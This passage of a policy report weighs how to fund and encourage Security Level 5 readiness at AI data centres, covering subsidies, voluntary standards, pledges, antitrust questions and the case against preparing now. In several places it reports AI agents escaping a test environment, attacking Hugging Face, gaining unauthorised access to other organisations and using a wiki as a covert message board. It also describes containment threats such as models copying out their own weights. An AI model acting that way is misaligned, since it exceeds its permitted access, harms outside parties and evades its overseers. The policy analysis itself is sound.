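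Some of the people who made these recommendations could profit from them. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold shares. They disclose that several of the recommendations, including partnerships, could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents, though that affects other chapters more than this one.

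RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The agenda does not independently support Nevo's essay, because he is one of the agenda's senior authors and works for RAND, the suggested neutral body.

### Who loses if SL5 is never needed

In the running example, there is an 80% chance that a site never needs SL5. If it never does, how the government pays determines who loses money. The table is based on an assumed readiness cost of $400 million for a one-gigawatt site.

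| Method | What the public pays for | Public loss if SL5 is never needed | Company loss if SL5 is never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Designs and prototypes | The grants, less the value of other uses for the research | $400 million if it builds the features |
| Tax credit of 25% | A quarter of the extra cost | $100 million | $300 million |
| Repayment of the extra cost | The features, but not the rest of the site | $400 million | Nothing, if the payment also covers delays |
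| Government ownership | The whole site | $400 million, plus any loss on a site that too few people want to use | Nothing |

Research grants risk the least public money per site because every company can use the results. But they don't pay for shielding any halls, so a company that already expects to lose money on readiness still has to pay the full $400 million.

A 25% tax credit is easy to run and gives the company a reason to control costs, since the company still pays three-quarters of them. But the credit only brings the company in the running example to break-even, and a more sceptical company would turn it down. The credit is also worth less to a new company without a tax bill, unless the government pays it in cash.

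Repayment should persuade even a company that thinks SL5 will never matter, and Congress has used it before, for telephone companies that had to make their networks easier to wiretap. But a company that pays none of the bill has little reason to keep it down. The government could instead offer a fixed sum, say $400 million for a hall that passes inspection, and let the company keep whatever it saves. It would also have to allow for the cost of delays.

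Repaying companies the extra cost at twenty such sites would take $8 billion, less than a fifth of the $44 billion price of one gigawatt of ordinary data-centre capacity. But most of the $44 billion buys computing power that the government could use or rent out even if SL5 were never needed, whereas unneeded shielding is worth almost nothing. Owning the sites also lets the government decide when to activate SL5. A company that had taken $400 million for shielding might still refuse to cut its outside connections, so a repayment contract should specify who can order activation.

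### Rich companies, wasted money and state control

One objection is that AI companies don't need the help. Mother Jones says that the government is using national security to justify giving billions of dollars to technology companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, which has received at least $200 million from the Pentagon. A company that can afford a $44 billion site can afford to spend another 1% on security. It may choose not to, but the government could require it to by law, at little cost to taxpayers. The companies also create part of the risk by making something that foreign states want to steal, and most industries pay for their own security.

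Few industries have to defend themselves against the most capable states. It would be reasonable for companies to pay for protection up to SL4, which Gekker and colleagues think companies can fund themselves, and for the public to pay only for what SL5 adds. In return, the public could ask for computing time or the right to order activation.

Another objection is that the government would pay for features that companies would have built anyway. Some firms already have commercial reasons to build secure facilities. CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defence contractor, plan to run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defence in data centres accredited for secret intelligence work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. A readiness subsidy for such a site might raise the companies' profits without changing what they build.

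Some waste of this kind is tolerable. Suppose the government repays $400 million at each of twenty sites, and fifteen of them would have built the features without it. The $8 billion then secures five extra sites at $1.6 billion each, which is less than the average gain to society of $2 billion per site. On these numbers, the programme is worth its cost if it changes the decision at more than a fifth of the sites. In this example, the benefit would no longer exceed the cost if the chance of needing SL5 were much below 20%.

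State control is a harder problem, and it applies mainly to government ownership. A government that owns the building can decide which companies may use it, and could pressure a developer by threatening to shut it out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Some people in Washington want the state to go much further. Cowan recalls in a newsletter article, *The Soldier's Servant*, that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

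Developers might also struggle to check how their own models behave if they can't see the training data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon wants companies to train military versions of their models in accredited data centres, where company staff would rarely be allowed to see the data.

Contracts could limit the danger, for example by letting the government end a long lease only on a few stated grounds and by ensuring that only the developer holds the encryption keys for the weights. But a government could change the law or ignore the contract in an emergency, when control would matter most. Repayment avoids much of this problem because the company keeps the building, which is a good reason to prefer it for commercial sites.

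### What Washington had funded by late 2026

The Trump administration accepted part of this case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to the definition of SL5. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) reported that the plan also recommends technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST held a two-day online workshop to help develop these standards.

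The largest proposed sum is the Pentagon's request for $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its "AI Arsenal". *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the money would pay for AI supercomputers, chips and highly secure data centres, and that a Pentagon official described the infrastructure as government-owned. The request matches the scale of Nevo's last step, apparently without the pilots. The money is for military computing, so it would protect a developer's unreleased research models only if the Pentagon let the developer move them into its facilities. The funding was still only a request in August, when three of the four congressional committees had marked up the budget (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

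The Department of Energy has relied on private developers. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, and it later announced another at Portsmouth in Ohio.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Funding | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 gigawatts | $100 billion of private money, including power supply | Looking for tenants, completion expected in 2031 |
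| Portsmouth | SoftBank and its affiliate SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Public-private partnership, with $33.3 billion from Japan tied to gas power | Construction due to begin in 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 gigawatt | Private developer under a proposed lease | Negotiating the lease |

WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026) is the source for the Paducah details, and AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) is the source for Portsmouth. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency announced the choice of Amentum (NNSA, 2026). Under this model the government provides the land and private firms develop the data centres, so it differs from the government-owned sites that Nevo proposed.

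Readiness could still be cheap to add. If it costs as much per gigawatt as in the running example, it would add $720 million at Paducah, less than 1% of the project's cost. The Energy Department could offer to pay that before Brookfield finishes the design, even though the tenants aren't yet known. At Savannah River, the final agreement depends on safety and security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. Officials could use those reviews to ask about model weights as well as the site's nuclear work.

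The national laboratories have begun some relevant research. Executive Gov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands* reports that Oak Ridge has founded a data-centre institute with cybersecurity among its six research areas, although most of the others concern energy and cooling. FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission* reports that the Pacific Northwest laboratory has asked industry how to design, build and operate an AI data centre. Either laboratory could add radio shielding and secure construction to its work, which would be a modest start on Nevo's feasibility study.

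## The case for voluntary standards and informal pressure

Mandates, conditions and subsidies all require formal government action, such as passing a law, signing a contract or approving a budget. Voluntary standards and informal pressure do not, so they can influence a data centre while it is still being designed. President Trump announced a pledge on data-centre electricity on 24 February 2026, and seven companies signed it eight days later. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee more than four months after its introduction.

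Voluntary standards are also easy to correct. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence against their draft SL5 standard and say they may change its requirements. If 100 decibels turns out to be more shielding than racks need, they can publish a new version without waiting for a legislature. The engineers who would implement the standard can also help write it, and they are more likely than a civil servant to know whether a shielded rack leaves room for the cooling pipes.

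The weakness of informal methods is that companies can refuse. In the running example, readiness costs $400 million and saves the company $300 million on average, so these methods have to close the $100 million gap. They could do this by making readiness cheaper, by convincing the company that it will probably need SL5, or by making refusal expensive.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force had about 40 members in May 2025, when Thiergart described it in her talk. By March 2026 its technical group alone had about 100, who wrote and tested the requirements in working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. A second group, made up of executives and officials, gave direction and pointed out obstacles.

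The named contributors include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. Nobody on the list worked for Google at the time, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not appear on it. But the list is provisional and includes only people who wished to be named, so these companies may have taken part without being listed.

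A voluntary standard takes effect in a building through a lease or a construction contract. The developer adds the shielding requirements to its specification for a new hall, the architects include them in the drawings, and suppliers quote for the racks.

A common specification could also make readiness cheaper. Suppose a quarter of the $400 million pays for design and testing that twenty sites could share. Each site's cost for that work would fall from $100 million to $5 million, and its total cost to $305 million. The company would then lose only $5 million on average by building the features, so a little outside pressure could change its decision.

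The Task Force is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to Thiergart's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. If the mock-ups include shielding, builders could use them to find out what it costs and whether the cooling still works.

Official standards are another way to reach builders. NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart's talk on the SL5 draft for the same July workshop session as a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data-centre security. If NIST adopted parts of the draft, landlords who had never heard of the Task Force would probably start seeing them in tenders. Trade bodies could also help. TIA, a communications industry association, is writing DCE 9000, a voluntary standard for running data centres well, and aimed to show its members a full draft by the end of September. A later version could refer to the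 shielding rules.

Thiergart, who leads the voluntary effort, wants formal measures alongside it. She says that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires companies and government to work together. Her suggestions include cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a given security level.

### Protection against a company's own models

Companies might adopt the standard partly to protect themselves from their own AI. Its threat model (the attackers and methods it should stop) includes spies among the staff, tampering by suppliers, break-ins, network attacks, leaking signals, and data designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues add AI models that might sabotage research or copy their own weights to an outside computer. They say defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states, and they plan to cover this threat more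 directly in later versions.

Such behaviour became harder to dismiss in July 2026. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. A developer that has had such an incident may be willing to pay more for containment.

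That would not necessarily make a company pay for shielded walls. The defences that best contain a model are the air gap, the cap on outgoing data and the rules on signed code, and the company can leave much of that work until activation. A model is more likely to escape through a network than by radio. The case for building early is stronger for memory protection in the chips, which would stop a model that had taken over the host processor from reading the weights. Thiergart also thinks no containment could hold a superintelligent system forever, though it could delay an escape.

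### Tenants, insurers, lenders and staff

A large tenant can directly influence a building if it signs the lease before the design is fixed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft electricity pledge, shows how the lease terms might work. Because the draft also covered sites that signatories only rented, the firm expected that tenants might ask landlords to prove their compliance, pay compensation if they failed to comply, and share detailed information about their power supply. Landlords might then try to pass the costs back to tenants. The firm was writing only about electricity, but a lease could treat shielding in the same way.

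The developer's own customers deal less directly with the data centre. A bank that buys access to a model could ask about SL5 readiness, but it probably cares more about the security of its own data than about whether a foreign army can copy the model.

Insurers could charge less for a site that is ready for SL5. The discount would work best if the policy covered the loss of the model, but cyber insurance often excludes major attacks by states, which are the attacks SL5 is meant to stop. Insurance also does little about harm to people who have no claim against the company.

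Lenders have better timing, because they commit money before construction. Troutman Pepper Locke advises builders to consider how new electricity rules might affect the terms of their loans. Lenders might treat missing shielding as a similar risk if they thought future tenants would reject a building without it. Suppose a bank lends $14 billion, the typical cost of a one-gigawatt site without its computing hardware, and cuts the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point if the site is ready. The borrower would save $14 million a year, so it would need at least seven years to make up the $100 million gap.

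Staff can put pressure on a company from inside. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement shows that staff at rival companies can organise, but it was about the pace of research. Staff may be less eager to campaign for security rules that would make them work on air-gapped systems.

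### Volunteering under the threat of a law

Officials can sometimes persuade a company just by giving it new information. In the running example, the company would build if a briefing on foreign spies raised its estimate of *q*, the chance of needing SL5, from 20% to 27%. Officials can also warn that Congress may act if companies do not.

Economists have studied this second approach in environmental policy. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, which appeared in a journal in 1998, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate a voluntary agreement. If they fail, the legislature passes a law with probability *p*. The company therefore accepts an agreement if

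voluntary cost ≤ p × cost of the mandate

The regulator accepts if it expects the agreement to do at least as much good as waiting for the law. Both can gain, because an agreement saves administrative costs and lets the company choose the cheapest method. With a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much pollution it prevents depends on how likely the law is to pass.

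A company may expect no benefit from readiness because it would carry on without protection even if the need arose. If such a company sees a 25% chance of a law that would cost it $400 million, it will spend up to $100 million to avoid it. The table assumes a campus with ten equal halls that cost $40 million each to make ready.

| Chance of a $400 million mandate | Most the company will spend voluntarily | Halls it could make ready |
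|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | 5 |
| 25% | $100 million | 2 |
| 10% | $40 million | 1 |
| 5% | $20 million | 0 |

Two halls could still be useful if the developer kept its most sensitive models there. If the threat of legislation fell to 5% before construction, the company would not complete even one. A fall after construction would matter less, because companies don't remove working shielding when Congress loses interest, though they might well stop vetting their staff.

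The strength of the threat also depends on how the law would treat finished sites. If an unready site would need a $1.5 billion retrofit, a 25% chance of the law passing gives the company an expected cost of $375 million, nearly enough to pay for full readiness. If the law would exempt finished sites, a company could avoid it by building quickly and would have no reason to volunteer.

A threat against a whole industry is weaker still, because each company would rather the others volunteer. Dawson and Segerson (2003) examined this problem in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. Suppose one company's efforts would lower the chance of a law only from 25% to 20%. That reduction is worth $20 million to the company, so it won't spend $100 million on those efforts.

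*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) found that more uncertainty about the law could increase or decrease voluntary effort, which casts doubt on the usual view that the threat of regulation must be strong and credible. Their earlier paper, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), is less encouraging. It argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out something stronger, so such an agreement may be a sign that the threat has already gone.

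In the United States, the threat of a law requiring shielding is weak. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day the White House announced its accord with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them. Congress may still pass an AI law, but none of the leading bills would clearly require a shielded hall. A company deciding whether to shield voluntarily has to consider the chance of a shielding requirement, which is much smaller than the chance of some AI law.

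### The pledge on electricity

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) is the closest recent example of informal pressure on the design of data centres. It calls on companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centres need, so that households do not pay for it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March 2026, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026).

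The draft that Troutman Pepper Locke described a week earlier was more detailed. Companies would pay the full cost of new power generation and any grid upgrades, sign long-term contracts with utilities, and accept cuts to their supply when the grid was short of power. The draft also covered leased sites, so a company could not avoid these commitments by renting.

The companies also faced a threat of legislation. On 11 February Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GRID Act, which would require new data centres of 20 megawatts or more to get their power from outside the grid. More than 40 states had passed or were considering laws on data centres. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, another law firm's analysis, describes the pledge as a voluntary industry commitment in place of new legal duties. A pledge made under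 threat of legislation fits Segerson and Miceli's model, but this does not prove that the threat caused the companies to sign. They needed the electricity anyway, and paying for new power plants could help them get it sooner.

None of the commitments that Troutman Pepper Locke lists is about the security of AI models, but a similar pledge could be. Signatories could promise not to train or store frontier models in any new unshielded hall, owned or rented. A landlord that wanted them as tenants would then have to include shielding in its design. In July Trump extended the electricity pledge to governors, state legislators, power providers and data-centre developers, so a pledge can also reach landlords directly.

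Public support for a security pledge might be harder to build, since voters notice when their electricity bills rise but cannot see that a data hall lacks a radio shield. Enforcement would also be a problem. At the March signing, one speaker said that the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). A president who loses interest or leaves office may not hold companies to their pledge.

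### The August talks and the September accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for major AI developers to submit new models to the government 30 days before release. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, but the deadline passed on 1 August with no public announcement. A few days later the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finish the plan. The Standard reported that the review would apply only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control.

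The review covers the cybersecurity risks that models create, such as their ability to attack other computers. It may also cover how companies guard their models' weights, but the White House did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

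The accord's controls are about how models behave. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted text doesn't mention foreign spies, stolen weights or buildings. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

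| | Electricity pledge | August talks | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main request | Supply or pay for the power that data centres need | Let the government review closed models before release | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |
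| Protection of weights | Not among the reported terms | Terms not public | Not in the quoted wording |
| Design of buildings | Power supply, with leased sites in the draft | Terms not public | Not in the quoted wording |

The administration has since tried to make the accord more concrete. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

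The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could discuss SL5 readiness at those meetings, and are well placed to do so because Nvidia designs the chips that several of the others buy. A board committee could ask to see the shielding plan before it approved a new site, and the outside auditor could check whether the builders had followed it. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which run many of the data centres that AI developers rent, would have to join separately.

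### When a request becomes a threat

A company may have little real freedom to refuse a request from an official who controls something it needs. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. The court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the NRA's right to free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress views they dislike.

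This ruling would not normally prevent officials from requesting shielding, because such a request has nothing to do with anyone's views. It could matter if officials pressured only a developer that had criticised them. In other cases, a company would have to argue that the official lacked the legal power to carry out the threat. An energy official can safely explain why SL5 matters and ask a builder to prepare for it. The builder has a much better case if the official adds that its permit will otherwise take an extra year, when no law makes security a ground for delay.

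A company that depends on the government for permits, contracts and export licences has good reasons to give in quietly to an informal request, so it may never challenge the request in court. Informal pressure can therefore force companies to do things that Congress never approved, without the hearings and public comments that usually come before a new regulation.

### Secret terms and favoured companies

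In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" and that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. Semafor's columnist thought the secrecy made some sense, because the review could give the government an early look at cyber capabilities that it would want to hide from rivals. He also acknowledged that nobody tests cars or medicines in secret, and that a secret process does not inspire confidence.

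Officials can tell data-centre builders what they need to know without revealing what has to stay secret. The government has good reason to hide how it learned about a foreign operation, but less reason to hide how thick a shield should be. A landlord who was not at the meeting cannot build to a specification it has not seen. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Standard that the country still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for judging the security of frontier models. Predictability is especially valuable to builders who have to choose the walls two years before the building opens.

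Private arrangements also make it easy to favour friends. An official could accept a weak plan from one company and reject a better plan from another, and outsiders could not compare them. An independent body could judge the plans instead, but independence can be hard to protect. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Published requirements would help because a rejected company could show that its hall met them.

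### Agreements between rivals

Competition law may make it harder for companies to act together. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to any company doing so on its own.

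Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2026) that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

A technical standard for shielding should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it leaves each company free to build as many data centres as it likes. The Task Force also reduces the risk by publishing its draft and letting companies decide separately whether to follow it. An agreement among the largest developers not to rent unshielded halls would be riskier, since landlords could call it a boycott and customers could complain about higher prices.

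But separate decisions do not solve the problem of competition, because a company that would build the features alongside its rival may not build them alone. Each company needs assurance that the other will build them too, but an agreement that provides it is also the kind most likely to attract a lawsuit. Congress could protect such an agreement with a narrow exemption that allowed companies to commit jointly to a published security standard but not to discuss prices, customers or the pace of research.

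## The case against preparing for Security Level 5 now

In the running example, there is a four in five chance that a site never needs SL5 and its owner has spent $400 million for nothing. There seems to be little published criticism of SL5 readiness itself, so the best case against it must draw on writing about AI regulation, open models or government secrecy. The arguments concern speed, priorities, the value of stolen weights and the concentration of power.

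### Slower construction and sites abroad

The added cost of preparing now is a weaker objection than the delay. If readiness adds 1% to the price of a site, a company with $440 billion to spend on ten gigawatts would get 9.9 gigawatts for the same money. A three-week delay could double the cost of readiness.

Figures on computing power weaken another of the sceptics' arguments, that slower construction in America helps China. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks from July 2026 by Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times the effective computing power that DeepSeek has in total. A few weeks' delay at some American sites would hardly close a gap of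 that size, though a year's delay at all of them might.

Builders could also go abroad, because a rule that applied only to American sites would make foreign ones more attractive. Nobody prominent appears to have made this argument about SL5 in particular. A data centre abroad may be easier for a hostile state to infiltrate, so a mandate that drove even a few of the most important sites overseas could leave model weights less secure than no mandate at all.

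Whether companies would move abroad depends mostly on how much moving or staying would delay their opening. A company that moved to save $400 million would lose the whole saving if the move delayed its opening by three weeks. But if shielding added a three-month delay at home, the company could gain about $2.2 billion by leaving.

The US government can reduce this temptation by attaching the same security terms to the export licence for the chips, but it would have to enforce them, and its enforcement record is mixed. According to Transformer, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Shielding should be easier to police than remote access, because an inspector can test a wall but may never learn who is logging in from another country.

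Preparing a site for SL5 makes activation more likely. An official will hesitate to order SL5 if the order would close a site for three months, and will hesitate less if the shielding is already there. Supporters of preparation want this, and they usually answer worries about the speed of research by pointing out that a site can be ready for SL5 without activating it. But a developer that fears a hasty order has a reason to oppose the shielding as well as the order. A law or contract could ease that fear by stating who may order activation and on what evidence.

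### Basic security first

AI companies had several embarrassing security failures in 2026, and radio shielding would have prevented none of the best-known ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists many of them. About 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also turned a German wiki into a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

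In *EFF to Lawmakers*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that ordinary precautions such as stronger monitoring and sandboxing (confining a system to a sealed test environment) could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026). It wants new legislation to concentrate on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to close gaps in existing law that let companies endanger the public. Two months later, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) added that developers had not noticed most of the incidents until long afterwards because their monitoring was poor.

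This argument is strong when applied to SL5. A developer that can't tell when its own software is attacking outsiders is unlikely to notice a patient foreign spy. An attacker also needs only one way in, so shielding does little good while easier routes stay open.

Suppose a state has a 90% chance of stealing the weights over the network and, independently, a 30% chance of stealing them with the help of radio leaks. Its overall chance is 93%, and perfect shielding would lower that by only three percentage points. If the company first improves its network security so that the 90% becomes 10%, the overall chance is 37%, and the same shielding would lower it by 27 points, nine times as much.

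But a builder can't always buy security measures in order of value. A developer can improve its monitoring in a hall that is already running, whereas Thiergart and colleagues write that the long-lead features "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". If a site gets approval now and opens in two years, the developer can use that time to repair its ordinary security. Gekker and colleagues think reaching SL3 takes about a year.

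This reply assumes that the developer will fix everything else before it needs SL5. If there is only a 50% chance of that, society's expected saving from readiness at the site falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If the chance is below 20%, the expected saving is less than the $400 million that the shielding costs. A government could therefore reasonably ask for evidence of competent monitoring before it pays for readiness.

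Basic security measures and shielded construction compete for money less than they seem to, because monitoring mainly takes security engineers' time, while shielding takes builders and suppliers. They do compete for the attention of Congress, which may pass only one law on AI security in several years. If so, EFF has the stronger case for what that law should cover, because isolation and monitoring address kinds of harm that have already happened. Leases and building contracts could still include requirements for Security Level 5 readiness.

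Other groups object to new requirements more generally. The American Fintech Council, in its *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk*, asks the administration to build on established guidance instead of duplicating it. The draft SL5 standard largely does this because it is an overlay. The think tank R Street, in *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration* (2025), favours voluntary best practices developed through NIST and wants policymakers to define which risks are acceptable. A company following that advice could still choose to prepare for SL5, but it could also decide to accept the risk of an attack with a budget of $1 billion.

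### What a thief would gain

Rivals can learn a good deal from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* reports an allegation that three Chinese firms used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, have called distillation "stealing", though Transformer points out that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it.

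Distillation may also become cheaper. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let them move reasoning traces, the record of a model's working, from one model to another. Shielding a data hall does not stop a rival from distilling a model through a customer account.

A state that waits can get a strong model for free, because anyone may download the weights of open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best of these models can now do many of the coding tasks that drove the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

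| Date of estimate | What Epoch AI compared | Average or typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure is an average, and the data behind it are noisy. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range runs from about 148 to 159, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, a strong OpenAI model released the same week.

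The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. The post warns that its data are imperfect and that private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

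Theft still does harm when the lag is only four months. For simplicity, suppose the $10 billion of harm in the running example all comes from a rival gaining twelve months, and that harm is proportional to the time gained. A four-month gain would then do $3.3 billion of harm. With a 20% chance of needing SL5, readiness would be worth about $670 million to society, still more than it costs. Readiness would stop being worthwhile if the rival gained less than about ten weeks.

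A lead of a few months over open models can also help defenders. In an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. When closed models have such abilities six months before open ones, software companies have time to prepare, but a thief who stole a closed model could take that time away.

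Sceptics also point out that no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. In the nearest case, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, they guessed the model's online location using information from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data. One of them also had access through contract work. They used the model but apparently didn't copy the weights. The case is stronger evidence for EFF's view that basic precautions come first than it is for shielding.

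The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that states aren't trying. An intelligence agency has no reason to announce a success, and developers that overlooked their own agents' attacks might also overlook a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of advanced AI and its risks, finds a general lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. However, Chinese open models still trail the American frontier, so if a Chinese developer has stolen a frontier model, it probably hasn't yet used what it learned in a public release.

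The best reply is that Epoch AI mostly compares released models when it measures the lag, and a rival could gain more time by stealing an unreleased one. If a developer uses its best model internally for six months before selling it, a rival that steals it on the first day gains ten months instead of four. The rival also can't distil a model it can't query, so the lag may grow as developers keep more of their best models internal.

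Gekker and colleagues say that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". With a four-month lag, that is plausible only if internal models speed up research so much that a small lead grows into a large one. Readiness is worth less to anyone who doubts that this will happen during the life of a building approved today.

A thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. Liang expects China's chip shortage to last at least three years, and a developer with few chips could run only a few copies of a stolen research model at once. The shortage probably reduces what China could do with stolen weights before about 2029, but it also gives China more reason to want them, because a developer could get the model without a training run, which also takes a great many chips.

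None of these arguments makes sabotage less dangerous, since it requires neither chips nor a copy of the weights.

### Closed sites and concentrated power

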